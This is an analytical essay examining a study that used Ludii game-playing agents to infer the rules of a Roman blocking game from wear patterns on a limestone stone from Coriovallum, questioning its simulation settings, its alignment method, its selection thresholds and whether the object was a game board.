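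Repetition is a bigger problem. If the hare can always get away, its player has no reason to do anything else, and the players may go back and forth between the same few positions forever. In *repetitions* (2019), another forum thread, unhandyandy guesses that the losing player can force this in many simple games, so the rules have to deal with it. Traditional rules often don't; Ludii's summary of the hare game from Funen, for example, has no rule about repetition.

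A designer can fill the gap in several ways, which lead to different wear. Without a rule against repetition, the pieces may move back and forth along one or two edges hundreds of times. Ludii has an optional rule that forbids any move leading to an earlier position, which would push the pieces onto other edges. This rule could decide the winner in a blocking game, because a hare whose only exit leads to a forbidden position has no legal move and loses. In one of the hare games that Winther describes, the hare loses if a position occurs three times, so it has to keep finding new routes.

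*Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) notes that tests in Ludii often need a move limit to guarantee that a game ends. Piette and colleagues explain in their guide that, by default, Ludii declares a draw after 10,000 moves or 1,250 turns per player, whichever comes first. A two-player game with one move per turn therefore reaches the limit after 2,500 moves.

A few such draws could outweigh the other games. Suppose that 988 out of 1,000 playouts end after 30 moves and the other 12 run to the limit. The 988 games contain 29,640 moves, and the 12 contain 30,000. If the researchers added up all the moves, about 1% of the games would contribute half of the edge use, and most of that half might come from aimless shuffling. A lower limit would reduce the problem, and so would leaving out unfinished games, as Barbero did in his experiments on game length.

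Crist and colleagues do not mention a repetition rule, a move limit or the number of drawn games in the article. They have published about 9 GB of data and software for repeating the simulations, which anyone may reuse freely, according to their dataset record. Readers could check these files for the settings. If draws were rare, most of this concern goes away.

### Do people move like the agents?

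The method assumes that agents designed to play as well as possible push their pieces along roughly the same lines as people did. Crist and colleagues acknowledge that this is uncertain, because people also play for fun, and social and physical pressures outside the game affect what they do. They reply that people can play close to optimally when a game is short and simple, so the gap between human and agent play should be smaller here than in a larger game.

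This argument has some merit, because someone who has played a small blocking game fifty times will probably know most of its traps. But beginners, children, or people who were talking or drinking while they played may also have used the stone a good deal.

Browne described a different aim for Ludii in the 2020 forum thread. He wanted its agents to play at the level of an "average human", which he defined as winning about half their games against the better half of players. For some games this would mean making the agents weaker. He warned that very strong agents could skew the measurements, because their games would not reflect what average players experience. The Coriovallum study does not describe adjusting its agents' strength in this way.

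Barbero's thesis shows that the choice of agent can affect even a measurement as basic as game length. He had several agents play nine well-known games and compared the length of their games with the expected length. Better agents usually came closer, but not always. In English draughts, the UCT agent's games were more than twice as long as expected. In nine men's morris, looking three moves ahead gave a much worse estimate than looking two ahead. He points out that Ludii's agents were all designed to win, not to measure games. He did not test blocking games or count moves along edges, so we can't tell from his results how large the error would be on the Coriovallum boards.

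Even perfect players need not move alike, because a solved game can have many equally good moves. In the position on the six-point board, all four of the dogs' moves lead to a forced win. F–E wins in two dog moves, while the other three take four. The hare has no choice after either F–E or F–C, so these two lines are easy to compare:

| First move | Full sequence (dogs and hare in turn) | Edge use |
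|---|---|---|
| F–E | F–E, A–D, B–A | AB, AD and EF once each |
| F–C | F–C, A–D, B–E, D–A, C–B, A–D, B–A | AD three times; AB, BC, BE and CF once each |

Ludii's agent would always choose the first line once it found the win. A person who only wanted to trap the hare might be just as happy with the second, and would never touch the edge between E and F. If the players were counting moves, the second line would be a mistake, so whether these moves are equally good depends on a scoring rule that we cannot infer from the stone.

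The reply about small games therefore gives a reason to think that people played well, but not that they chose the same moves as Ludii's agents when several moves were good. The agents choose among good moves by speed, the evaluation function or chance, rather than by habit, imitation or what is comfortable to reach, as people do.

Some edges should be less sensitive to all this. In both lines above, the hare has to use the edge between A and D, which accounts for a third of the moves in one line and three sevenths in the other. Moves that the board and the rules force on the players should be about as frequent whoever is playing. Where the players have a choice, the agents' preferences are a much weaker guide to what people did in Coriovallum.

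## Converting piece movements into a predicted wear pattern

To compare the playouts with a worn stone, Crist and colleagues assumed that more moves along an edge would cause more wear beside it. They also reflected or rotated some of the games before combining them. That step needs the most care, because it can make one diagonal stand out even if no diagonal is special.

### Counting moves along an edge

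The article reports edge use without printing a formula. The natural one is

u(e) = n(e) / N

where n(e) is the number of moves along edge e, in either direction, and N is the number of moves along all edges together. The values add up to 1, so on a board with 15 edges the mean edge use is 1/15, or 6.7%.

Board 6 has 15 edges and ten sites. Ajedrecista, in *OT*, a thread that de Groot started on the chess-programming forum TalkChess, labels the sites like this:

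```
a3---b3---c3---d3
|  /          \  |
a2--------------d2
|  \          /  |
a1---b1---c1---d1
```

The diagonals cut off the corners of the rectangle and do not cross in its middle. Two of them meet each end of the centre line, a2–d2. On other readings of the stone they meet the side at separate points, which is why Scientific American describes an oblong octagon inside a rectangle. (The article's pictures show the board turned by a quarter.)

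Ajedrecista had Ludii's online agent play both sides of a four-against-two game on this board. That agent uses UCT, which the agents in the study did not, but the counting works the same way. The dogs start on the bottom row and the hares in the top corners, and the hares move first.

| Piece | Route | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand hare | d3 → c3 → d3 → c3 → d2 → d1 → d2 → d3 | 1 to 7 |
| Left-hand hare | Stays on a3 | None |
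| First dog | a1 → a2 → b3 | 1 and 4 |
| Second dog | b1 → a2 | 5 |
| Third dog | c1 → d2 | 7 |
| Fourth dog | d1 → d2 → d3 → c3 | 2, 3 and 6 |

Both hares end up stuck in the top corners after 14 moves.

| Edge | Moves | Edge use |
|---|---|---|
| c3–d3 | 4 | 28.6% |
| d1–d2 | 3 | 21.4% |
| d2–d3 | 2 | 14.3% |
| a1–a2 | 1 | 7.1% |
| Each of the four diagonals | 1 | 7.1% |
| Each of the other seven edges, including the centre line | 0 | 0% |

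Eleven of the 14 moves are on the right half of the board. The rules don't favour the right, so the mirror image of this game would have been just as good.

Many games can be combined by adding up all the moves, which gives long games more weight, or by averaging the percentages, which gives every game the same weight. Adding up the moves is closer to what happens to a stone, since a long game rubs it more, but agents that shuffle back and forth until they reach a move limit also distort the result more.

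### From passes to worn stone

Engineers usually start from Archard's law when they estimate sliding wear. The Coriovallum study does not invoke it, but the law makes the assumption behind the study explicit. *A multiscale model of friction considering the influence of third-body wear particles* (2025) gives it as a rate, which adds up over a whole slide to

V = K × F × s / H

Here V is the volume of material lost, F the force pressing the surfaces together, s the sliding distance and H the hardness of the softer material, in this case the limestone. K is a number that depends on the materials and the conditions between them.

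To get from volume to depth, *A DEM-driven machine learning framework for abrasive wear prediction* (2025) divides by the contact area, assuming that the wear is even across it. Suppose a counter slides along an edge of length L and rubs a strip of width w. One pass removes a volume of K × F × L / H from an area of L × w. The length cancels, so after n passes the strip is lower by

h = n × K × F / (H × w)

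Each pass therefore removes more stone from a long edge than from a short one, but does not wear it any deeper. If the other quantities are the same across the board, depth is proportional to the number of passes, so a depth map should be compared with how often each edge is used. Crist reasons the same way when he tells Leiden University that people used the traces more intensively where they are a fraction of a millimetre deeper.

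Because of the same proportionality, a small number of simulated games can represent a large number of real ones. *Simulating Wear On Total Knee Replacements* (2017) uses this method for artificial joints. A standard test runs for five million walking cycles, far too many to compute, so the simulation calculates the wear from one cycle and multiplies it. It also reshapes the worn surface at intervals, because changes to the surface affect later contact. Counting edge use omits this effect, although a smooth groove or strip might well guide how counters move later.

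We cannot use the law to calculate how many games people played. According to *Rubber Wear* (2025), wear is in most cases proportional to force and distance once the surfaces have run in, but the wear coefficient K ranges from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹. K cancels when we compare two edges of the same stone, but its range makes the absolute numbers nearly useless. With illustrative values of 1 newton for the force, 20 mm for the width of the strip and 1 gigapascal for the hardness, lowering the strip by 0.1 mm would take 20,000 passes at the top of the range and 20 billion at the bottom. Only the first figure is believable for a game board, so if play did remove that much stone, either Norroy limestone wears very easily or there was grit under the counters. Rubbing a glass counter over a piece of the limestone would help to settle this.

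### Where passes and depth come apart

Lifting a counter instead of sliding it adds to the move count but not to the wear. This doesn't distort the predicted wear pattern if players lifted counters equally often on every edge, but it does if they slid them along the open sides and lifted them in crowded corners, where counters get in each other's way.

Pressing twice as hard along an edge wears it as much as making twice as many moves along it, and players may well press differently when reaching across the board than when pulling a counter towards themselves.

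The width of the counters is a harder problem. Near a corner, the two sides and the diagonal are so close together that a counter moving along one line also rubs the stone beside the others. A counter standing on any site also covers the ends of all the edges that meet there. In the game above, seven of the 14 moves begin or end at d2, though no single edge there carries more than three, so the stone might wear most around d2 rather than along any one line. A simulation could allow for this by spreading each move over the full width of a counter and adding up the overlaps. Crist and colleagues compared totals for whole edges instead.

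In rulesets that start with an empty board, players first place their pieces, which hardly rubs the stone, so placements should not count towards edge use. Resetting the board between games could matter more. At the end of the example, the dogs are on a2, b3, c3 and d2, and they have to return to the bottom row for the next game. Sliding them back by the shortest routes would add six passes, four of them along diagonals. That is as many diagonal passes as in the whole game, and it would raise the diagonals' share from 29% to 40%. Most people would probably pick the pieces up instead. But because these games are short, a habit of sliding them back would leave a visible share of the wear, which no simulation of legal moves would predict.

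### Right hands and fixed seats

On a symmetrical board, a corner and its mirror image are equally useful to an agent, so it plays in both about equally often over 1,000 playouts.

People may be less impartial than the agents. Crist and colleagues suggest that a right-handed player may play more often on the right, and that it matters where the players sit. They also cite research showing that chess players often prefer familiar positions and sequences of moves to equivalent alternatives. Somebody who has trapped a hare in one corner may set the same trap there next time. Habits like these would wear down one diagonal but not its mirror image, as on the stone, whereas the agents' combined edge use would be the same for both.

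I find it hard to get from handedness alone to a single worn diagonal, though.

Two right-handed players facing each other have their right hands at diagonally opposite corners, so they should wear down two diagonals. One diagonal would be noticeably more worn only if the player in one seat made most of the diagonal moves, for instance because the dogs always started on the same side. Swapping roles between rounds would even out the wear if the players kept their seats and set up the pieces the other way round. Turning the stone, which weighs less than 4 kg, would also even it out.

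### Lining up the playouts

To allow for such habits, Crist and colleagues transformed the playouts so that their edge use became as similar as possible. A symmetry transformation reflects or rotates the whole record of a game and leaves the play itself unchanged. Ajedrecista lists four for the ten-site board, counting the one that does nothing:

| Transformation | What changes places | Where a2–b1 goes |
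|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | a2–b1 |
| Left–right reflection | a and d, b and c | d2–c1 |
| Top–bottom reflection | Rows 1 and 3 | a2–b3 |
| Half-turn | Both of the above | d2–c3 |

The board's symmetries make its diagonals interchangeable. They also reduce the 3,150 ways of arranging four dogs and two hares on the board to 810 distinct arrangements.

The starting position can remove some of this freedom. With the dogs on the bottom row and the hares in the top corners, only the left–right reflection leaves the setup unchanged. The other two transformations put the dogs at the top, which is the same game played from the other side of the table. But the statistics depend on whether the algorithm could use all four transformations or only two, and the article does not specify which.

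Write uᵢ for the list of edge-use values in playout i, and gᵢ for the transformation applied to it. The problem is then to choose g₁, g₂, … so as to maximise

Σ sim(gᵢuᵢ, gⱼuⱼ), summed over all pairs of playouts i < j

where sim is some measure of how alike two lists are. Crist and colleagues describe the aim in words but do not print the measure. With four transformations and 1,000 playouts there are 4⁹⁹⁹ combinations that differ, a number with just over 600 digits, so nobody can try them all. They used a greedy algorithm, which makes the best available choice at each step and never goes back to revise it. A simple version would leave the first playout as it is, try the second in all four orientations, keep the one that best matches the first, add the two together and go on to the third. This takes about 4,000 comparisons. The result may depend on which playout comes first, and it need not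 be the best possible one.

A common way to measure similarity is to multiply the two values for each edge and add up the products. With that choice, the effect of the alignment follows from a line of algebra:

|Σ gᵢuᵢ|² = Σ |uᵢ|² + 2 × Σ (gᵢuᵢ · gⱼuⱼ)

The left-hand side is the sum of the squares of the combined edge-use values. The first term on the right is fixed, because a transformation only moves numbers from one edge to another. The last term is twice the total similarity, so maximizing the similarity between playouts also maximizes the sum of squares. For a fixed total edge use, that sum grows as use becomes more concentrated. Such an algorithm therefore searches for the most uneven combined pattern that the symmetries allow.

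### How alignment can create a busy diagonal

Suppose that in every game the players make 40% of their diagonal moves along one diagonal and 20% along each of the others, and that chance decides which one they favour.

| | Diagonal A | Diagonal B | Diagonal C | Diagonal D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Game 2 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Game 3 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Game 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
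| Average without alignment | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Average after alignment | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The first average correctly predicts the wear if players have no preference between the diagonals, and the second does if they always favour the same one. If people stick to diagonal A in a fraction c of their games and choose at random in the rest, its share is (25 + 15c)%, so a habit that holds in half the games gives 32.5%. Real players were presumably somewhere between the two, but estimating c from the stone would require assuming the rules that the study set out to find.

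This defence of alignment works only if players really favour one diagonal in each game. In a short game, one diagonal will usually get the most moves by chance. If a game has four diagonal moves, as in the example above, and each falls on a random diagonal, the busiest diagonal gets 53% of them on average. With eight moves, it gets 44%. If the algorithm turns every game so that its busiest diagonal lies in the same place, the aligned average will show these shares even though the players have no preference. Players' habits could not produce this pattern on a real stone, because players cannot know in advance which diagonal will be busiest.

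Ajedrecista's test games suggest that the four-against-two game is short enough for alignment to matter. In 20 games by the online agent, the dogs needed about 13 moves on average, so a whole game had about 25 moves spread over 15 edges. If each move were equally likely to fall on any edge, aligning games by their busiest diagonal could raise that diagonal's share to 14% of all moves in a 15-move game and 12% in a 30-move game. The study's first filter required twice the mean, which is 13.3% on this board. The 14% and 12% figures are upper limits because the algorithm compared all edges, not just diagonals, but they are uncomfortably close to the filter's threshold.

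Statisticians call a more extreme form of the problem "Einstein from noise". *Einstein from Noise* (2024) describes what happens when researchers shift each of many images of pure noise to the position where it best matches a picture of Einstein, then average them. The result resembles Einstein, although the noise would have averaged out to nothing without the shifting. The problem arises in practice in cryo-electron microscopy, where researchers reconstruct molecules from very noisy images.

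Running 100,000 playouts per configuration instead of 1,000 would give a more precise answer with the same distortion. *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems* (Yin and Ling, 2026) shows a similar effect in a related kind of alignment, where averaging more observations can make the false structure more stable without removing the bias.

The parallel is limited in a way that favours the study, because the algorithm aligned the playouts with each other rather than with the stone. It could create a busy diagonal, but it could not steer the remaining edges towards the stone's wear pattern. However, a greedy algorithm makes its own template from the first few playouts. *Expectation-maximization for low-SNR multi-reference alignment* (2025) discusses comparable methods, including clustering methods, in which the starting guess can bias the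 result.

### The results with and without alignment

Crist and colleagues checked their results with and without transforming the playouts. Of the nine configurations that fitted the stone, eight met the criteria either way, and one, a four-against-two game, met them only with the transformation. The other eight are all blocking games, six of them with four pieces against two, so the transformation cannot be the reason blocking games fitted best.

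It is less clear what the eight untransformed results look like. If a game has left–right symmetry and the agents choose at random between equivalent moves, a diagonal and its mirror image should be about equally busy over 1,000 playouts. A configuration could still fit, because the criteria require the worn diagonal to be among the busiest lines, not the only busy diagonal, and they allow heavy use around the laterally opposite corner. But on the stone, the wear near that corner is far fainter than the wear along the smooth diagonal. For such a game, the untransformed playouts would explain why that kind of diagonal wears, but a habit or a fixed seat would be needed to explain why one wore so much more than its mirror image.

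Some of the eight may have asymmetrical starting positions, and one diagonal could see more movement for that reason alone. Crist and colleagues published an R script with the simulation files, so readers can compare the mirror-image diagonals themselves.

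## Selecting the rulesets that fit the stone

Crist and colleagues narrowed 130 configurations to nine in two steps. They first removed every configuration that failed a numerical filter, then judged the edge use of each remaining one against six criteria.

### The twofold filter

A configuration passed the filter only if it had a diagonal with at least twice the mean edge use. A game in which players spread their moves evenly, or keep to the sides of the rectangle, cannot explain the smooth zone along one diagonal of the stone.

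The threshold depends on how many edges the board has. On board 6, with 15 edges, it is 13.3% of all moves. Ajedrecista, in de Groot's forum thread, counts 19 edges on another of the boards that produced a match, which lowers the threshold to 10.5%. A diagonal with 12% of the moves would pass on the larger board but fail on the smaller one. This makes some sense, because the moves on a larger board are spread over more edges. But edges that pieces hardly ever use also lower the mean, so a few of them near the rim can help a diagonal pass.

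### The six criteria

| Criterion | Reason |
|---|---|
| 1. One diagonal is among the most-used lines. | The most obvious wear on the stone follows a diagonal. |
| 2. This diagonal is in the same position as the worn one. | The smooth zone is at one particular corner. |
| 3. Only the bottom and side edges next to the diagonal may have more use than the diagonal. | The three lines are too close together for anyone to tell their wear apart. |
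| 4. The centre line has no more than the mean edge use. | The centre line shows very little wear. |
| 5. Pieces use most of the board, though up to a third of the lines may go unused. | The surface is lower around the lines in general. |
| 6. The edges next to the laterally opposite corner may have high use. | The microscope showed traces of use there. |

Crist and colleagues state the reasons for criteria 3, 4 and 6. The other reasons follow from their description of the wear.

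Some of these criteria can hardly rule anything out. A symmetrical board such as board 6 can be reflected to put any diagonal at the bottom right, as the article's pictures do, so the position of the busy diagonal is a weak test. A diagonal that passes the filter and has at most two busier edges is bound to be among the most-used lines. The allowance for unused lines is also generous if "unused" means no moves at all, because even an unpopular edge will usually have a few moves across 1,000 playouts.

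The last criterion is a permission, so it cannot reject a configuration either. The other criteria already allow heavy movement along the edges near the opposite corner, as long as it does not exceed movement along the worn diagonal. The article does not make clear whether the permission adds nothing or exempts those edges from that limit. If it exempts them, a configuration could qualify with more movement near the corner, where the wear is barely detectable, than along the diagonal, where it is clearly visible.

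In practice, a configuration that passed the filter could still fail in two main ways. It could have too much movement on the centre line, or a busier edge away from the worn corner.

### An invented example

Suppose that board 6 had an extra playing site halfway along the centre line. It would have 16 edges and a mean edge use of 6.25%, so a diagonal would need 12.5% to pass the filter. Here are two invented configurations on this board:

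| Edges | Configuration A | Configuration B |
|---|---|---|
| Worn diagonal | 13% | 13% |
| Bottom edge next to it | 14% | 14% |
| Side edge next to it | 12% | 12% |
| Three edges at the opposite corner | 9% each | 7% each |
| Two remaining diagonals | 4% each | 4% each |
| Two halves of the centre line | 4% each | 7% each |
| Six remaining edges | 3% each | 3% each |

Configuration A fits the stone. The diagonal gets more than 12.5% of the moves, and the only busier edge is the bottom one beside it. Pieces use every line, and each half of the centre line gets less than the mean share of moves. Configuration B has the same busy diagonal but doesn't fit, because each half of the centre line gets 7% of the moves, which is above the mean.

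The limit on the centre line is lenient, though. A configuration could qualify with 12.5% of its moves on the diagonal and 6.25% on each half of the centre line. If depth of wear is proportional to the number of passes, the centre line should then be worn half as deep as the diagonal. The difference on the stone seems larger, since the diagonal is visibly smooth and the centre line shows very little wear.

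Crist told Yellowstone Public Radio (2026) that in the nine remaining rulesets the pieces move along the lines in proportion to what the team found on the stone. The criteria are looser than this, since they compare a few lines with each other and with the mean. Two configurations with quite different edge use can both meet them.

### The nine configurations

All nine configurations that met the criteria are blocking games. Seven have four dogs against two hares, with the pieces on the board from the start. The other two have three dogs against two hares, and in one of them the players begin with an empty board and take turns placing their pieces.

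Every board produced at least one match. Board 6 produced three of the nine, so one of the other five boards must have produced two and the rest one each. The wear therefore did not determine how to read the incised lines.

Standard haretavl, with three dogs and one hare, did not qualify on any board. All nine matching rulesets give the prey two pieces. In Nollet (2026), *How a Belgian researcher reconstructed a nearly 1.800-year-old Roman board game*, a translated interview for the Flemish broadcaster VRT, Éric Piette says that the possible rules correspond strikingly well with games recorded in Scandinavia in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The type of game and the way the pieces move do match those games, but the number of pieces comes from the researchers' own variations.

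Crist and colleagues single out the four-against-two game because seven of the nine configurations that matched the wear were versions of it. How much this means depends on how many versions they tried, and the main text of the article doesn't give that number. If 50 of the 130 configurations were four-against-two games, 14% of them matched, compared with 2.5% of the others. If 100 were, the rate was about 7% in both groups.

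### The case for board 6

Crist and colleagues suggest that board 6 is the most likely reading of the lines, although they do not rule out the others. They base this partly on the simulations, in which board 6 produced three of the nine matches. Every configuration on board 6 that passed the twofold filter also met the six criteria, so the researchers rejected none by hand. All three matches are four-against-two games that fit the stone whether or not the researchers transformed the playouts.

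Board 6 does not seem to have had more chances than the other boards. The article illustrates six starting arrangements for haretavl on board 6, compared with nine on board 3, seven on board 4, six on board 5 and five each on boards 1 and 2.

Still, three matches are not many. If nine matches fell on six boards at random, some board would get three or more about 84% of the time. The three matches on board 6 are also versions of the same game, so they are not independent. The filter may explain the lack of rejections. A diagonal on a board with 15 edges needs a larger share of the moves to pass it than one on a board with 19, so the doubtful cases may already have been removed.

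Crist and colleagues' argument from the size of the pieces seems stronger. On board 6, the centre line and two diagonals share one playing site at each end. The 14-site board that Ajedrecista describes has three separate sites there instead, and a counter big enough to have caused the wear would cover all three. People do not usually accept this in a game that depends on whether a particular point is free. Like the rest of the method, the argument assumes that counters caused the wear.

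Piece size, however, is only useful for choosing between one site and three. To argue that the lines outside the rectangle are mistakes, Crist and colleagues rely instead on similar slips on other ancient boards and on board 6 having done well in the simulations.

### How to play

This is one version of the favoured game on board 6, with D for a dog, H for a hare and o for an empty site:

```
H----o----o----H   3
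|  /        \  |
o--------------o   2
|  \        /  |
D----D----D----D   1

a    b    c    d
```

1. The dogs start on the four points of one side and the hares on the two corners opposite.
2. The player with the dogs moves first, and the players then take turns.
3. On each turn, a player slides one piece along a line to the next point, which must be empty. Nobody may jump over a piece or capture one.
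4. The round ends when neither hare can move. The players write down how many moves the dogs made.
5. The players swap roles and play again. Whoever needed fewer moves with the dogs wins, and if the numbers are equal they play another pair of rounds.

Maastricht University's rule sheet for the public gives these rules. Nunc's blog post *AI reconstructs the rules of a forgotten Roman game* describes the same starting position rotated a quarter turn, with the dogs on the right.

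The matching four-against-two games differ in which player moves first, where the second player's pieces start, and which end of the board each side starts from. In Ludii's online version, for instance, the hares move first. Crist and colleagues suggest that players could have changed these details between games for variety without changing the wear much.

The board also varies, even within the rule sheet. Ajedrecista noticed that the sheet shows the ten-site board on its first page and the 14-site board on its second. Both boards are among the nine matches, but the game plays out differently on each. If the hares cooperate and the dogs move first, the dogs can win in three moves on the smaller board but need seven on the larger one.

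The corners are the natural places to trap a hare, since each has only two neighbours. Trapping hares in both top corners takes all four dogs, on a2, b3, c3 and d2. If the hares are on a1 and a3, three dogs are enough, because the one on a2 blocks both. If the hares are side by side on a3 and b3, they block each other, and two dogs, on a2 and c3, are enough. So a player with the hares should avoid crowding them together.

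Sometimes the dogs need to waste a move. Suppose any move by the hares would let the dogs trap them, but it is the dogs' turn. A dog that steps away and comes back uses two moves, and if a hare does the same, it is the dogs' turn again in the same position. Ajedrecista points out that the corner triangles solve this problem. A dog that goes round a triangle, say from a1 to a2 to b1 and back to a1, uses three moves, so the same position can recur with the hares to move.

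Each of these triangles includes a diagonal. Without the diagonals, every closed route on the board would have an even number of edges, and the dogs could never lose a move in this way. This may be part of why blocking games put so much traffic on the diagonals, though it doesn't explain why one diagonal would get more than the other three.

The rule sheet says what happens when the prey is trapped, but not when the dogs are, which a beginner could let happen. Suppose a dog moves from a1 to a2 and a hare replies from d3 to d2. If the dog goes back to a1, the other hare can move from a3 to a2, and all four dogs are stuck on the bottom row. The simplest solution is to adopt the usual rule of blocking games, that a player who cannot move loses.

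### One player keeps winning

In the VRT interview, Piette recalls a problem with the agents' play on the Dutch stone. The game seemed to be for two players, but one agent kept beating the other. According to Nollet, this led the team to conclude that it had to be a blocking game, in which the players have different objectives.

One-sided results are a poor way to identify a blocking game. Capture games in which a few pieces face many can be just as lopsided, and so can any game with a badly chosen starting position. Most of the 130 configurations were also blocking games before the agents played them. In the article, Crist and colleagues base their conclusion on edge use and don't report how often either side won. Piette was probably describing what the team first noticed, or simplifying for a general audience.

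His account does show players that the two roles are unequal. This matches Ajedrecista's 20 test games, in which the dogs won every time, in 6 to 25 moves. If both players know the hares will lose, the result of a single round means little, but swapping roles and counting moves makes the contest fair. Science News describes the same rule from the hares' side, with the win going to the player who avoids being blocked the longest.

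The number of moves is a noisy score, however. Ajedrecista compared two opening moves for the hares in ten games each. The hares lasted 13.3 moves on average when they opened along the top and 12.2 when they opened down the side. Dropping the three longest games from each group reversed the order, with averages of 10.4 for the top and 10.7 for the side. Two players would probably need several pairs of rounds to find out which of them is better. Perfect players, by contrast, would always need the same number of moves, so they would tie every time and replay forever.

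### Online versions

Crist's team named the game Ludus Coriovalli, "the game from Coriovallum". According to its release notes, the Ludii program previously listed the game as Thermenmuseum.

Other people have since made their own versions. One website, *How to Play Ludus Coriovalli*, has a board with 19 points. Its hares start at the middle right and win if they survive for 150 turns or if the same position occurs three times. None of this is in the *Antiquity* article. The extra rules make sense for an online game because they guarantee an ending and give the hare player a way to win. But they also reward that player for moving back and forth, which could change where the pieces move. The published configurations are therefore better for comparing play with the wear on the stone.

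### Thresholds and judgement

Crist and colleagues had to base their criteria on the wear on the stone, but the wear doesn't determine the numerical thresholds. Nobody knows how many more passes it takes to produce a visibly smooth zone than a faint one, so the filter could as easily have been one and a half or three times the mean, rather than twice. On board 6, a diagonal would then have needed 10% or 20% of the moves instead of 13.3%. The limit of a third for unused lines is just as arbitrary. Other criteria, such as "high" use near the opposite corner, have no numerical threshold.

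The article does not say whether the researchers fixed these thresholds before they saw the results. They had been working on the problem for a long time, and Ajedrecista found slides from an April 2022 workshop that already list candidate rulesets, plot some findings and set out the remaining analysis. This is a normal way for a new method to develop, and nothing suggests that anyone adjusted a threshold to get a particular game. But the criteria could still have changed as the team learned which patterns the simulations tended to produce.

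The case-by-case step also required somebody to judge whether each pattern of edge use resembled the stone, and the article doesn't say whether that person knew which rules had produced the pattern. Someone who expected a hare game could easily judge one more leniently without meaning to.

Other researchers can test much of this with the simulation files that Crist and colleagues published. The most useful check would be to vary the thresholds and see which configurations enter or leave the list. If several alignment games passed a filter of one and a half times the mean, the result would look fragile. The exact threshold would hardly matter if the list still contained only blocking games at anything from one and a half to two and a half times the mean. Researchers should also be able to find out from the same data how many four-against-two games the team tried, and whether any of the nine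 matches depends on exempting the edges near the opposite corner. They could also remove the ruleset names and ask several archaeologists to pick the patterns that look most like the wear.

The files are less likely to show when the researchers chose their criteria. To rule out the possibility that thresholds were adjusted to fit the results, a team would have to record them before running the simulations, preferably for a different board.

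## What a match can and cannot establish about the rules

If the thresholds are sound, people moved their pieces roughly as the agents did, and aligning the playouts did not create the busy diagonal, then the nine matches hold. How much they establish depends on the claim. The most modest claim is that somebody moved hard objects along the lines. Showing that this was play requires more evidence, showing that the game was a blocking game requires still more, and showing that it had the published rules requires the most.

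Each of these claims includes the ones before it, so the doubts accumulate. Take someone who is 95% sure about the hard objects, 85% sure that moving them meant play, and 60% sure that the play was a blocking game. That person should be only about 48% sure that people played a blocking game on the stone. (The percentages are made up.)

### Hard objects along the lines

No simulation is needed to infer that whoever wore down the stone was probably paying attention to its lines. The abrasion runs parallel to them. Crist and colleagues point out that grinding stones also wear unevenly because of how people move when they grind, but nobody needs lines to grind food or pigment.

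The microscope showed no scratches, which would have recorded the direction of movement, so the direction has to be inferred from the shape of the worn zone. But someone rubbing in small circles within the same strip might have left much the same surface. "Harder than limestone" is also a broad category that includes glass counters, but also iron, sand and most other building stone.

Even so, this is the best supported of the four claims. The doubt is mainly about what the objects were and why people moved them.

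### Was it play?

People cut lines into stone for many reasons, and Crist and colleagues reject several of them because of the block's size and shape. Roman builders drew plans on stone, such as a pavement at Baalbek in Lebanon, but at a much larger scale. The block's bevelled edge also means the lines could not have continued onto a neighbouring paving stone. Masons' cutting guides could be accurate to the millimetre, unlike this pattern, and were not meant to be visible. Makers of *opus sectile*, a mosaic of shaped stone tiles, usually cut the stone into thin plaques before shaping the tiles, but this block is 71 mm thick.

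Three other explanations remain open.

One possibility is that a mason was smoothing the surface to erase guidelines. This would explain why the abrasion follows the lines, and why one line has so much more of it, since the mason could have started there and then stopped. But Van Goor told Maastricht University that the block's neat edges indicate a finished product. Rubbing out a groove with a harder stone would probably also leave scratches, although a fine abrasive might not.

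Another possibility is that the stone was a tool, with lines to show a craftsman where to place an object and rub it down. Using such a tool would almost necessarily produce this kind of wear. Nobody has documented a tool of this kind, and Crist and colleagues call the idea purely speculative. Nobody has documented another game board with this pattern either, so the lack of parallels counts somewhat against both explanations. But incised game boards in general are a familiar kind of Roman object, which makes a board much more likely.

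The last possibility is that the stone was damaged after burial and the damage happened to fall around the lines. Coincidence is a poor explanation for a smooth zone whose inner boundary stays within 2 mm of the same distance from a diagonal. Handling since the discovery is harder to rule out, because at least some of it followed the lines. Someone went over the incised lines in pencil, and restorers later cleaned the stone. Graphite is softer than limestone, so the pencil is unlikely to have caused the wear. But the stone spent about a century in modern hands, with few records, before anyone studied its wear.

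According to The Business Times' *Archaeologists decode rules of an ancient Roman board game*, Ulrich Schädler, director of the Swiss Museum of Games, questions whether the stone is a genuine Roman relic at all and thinks it more likely to be a bored stonemason's doodle. Its straight but incoherent lines look nothing like the crudely scratched boards for ludus latrunculorum. Crist and colleagues thank him for discussing alternative interpretations with them, but he remains unconvinced and says, "Draw a geometrical pattern and I will invent a game."

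A doodle would explain the odd pattern but not the wear, because someone scratching lines to pass the time has no reason to keep rubbing the stone beside them. However, people might have found the doodle later and played on it. In that case, Schädler would be right that the lines were carved as a doodle, and Crist would still be right that the stone was used for a game.

Crist replied that the stone's uniqueness is the reason to study it, and that it represents a local tradition on the edge of the empire that Roman historians missed. This explains how a real game board could be unique, but it isn't evidence that this stone was a game board. Ancient Origins' *AI Cracks Rules of Roman Board Game Found in the Netherlands* cites a New Scientist report in which some experts were similarly cautious because well-attested ancient games often survive on several boards.

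Better records of the find would help more than further simulations. Jacqueline Meier, an anthropologist at the University of North Florida, told Science News that knowing more about the context and possible gaming pieces would allow more interpretations of the board's place in social life. That information would also help establish whether the stone was a game board at all.

Crist and colleagues conclude that the object was most likely a game board, though they cannot entirely rule out other interpretations. That seems about right, but much of the publicity left out the caveat. Antiquity announced that the object was "indeed a Roman board game", and DutchNews reported that experts had confirmed it. Karen Jeneson, the museum's curator, told Maastricht University that the team had found no alternative explanation, although the article she co-wrote lists three. Crist went a little further than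 the article in Flinders University's *AI sheds light on an ancient gaming mystery*, saying that the pattern and wear "point strongly to repeated play rather than another purpose".

### Is the argument circular?

Crist planned to confirm that the object was probably a game board by finding rules that reproduce its wear. This looks circular, because the researchers assumed that the lines were a board, used the wear to choose the rules, and then used the rules to explain the wear.

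The inference isn't strictly circular, because the simulations could have failed to match the wear. If no small game had produced a busy diagonal and a quiet centre line, the stone would have looked less like a game board. But a match means little if a stone worn by something other than play would probably have matched too. The study does not show whether it would, because it did not apply the procedure to wear with a known cause other than play.

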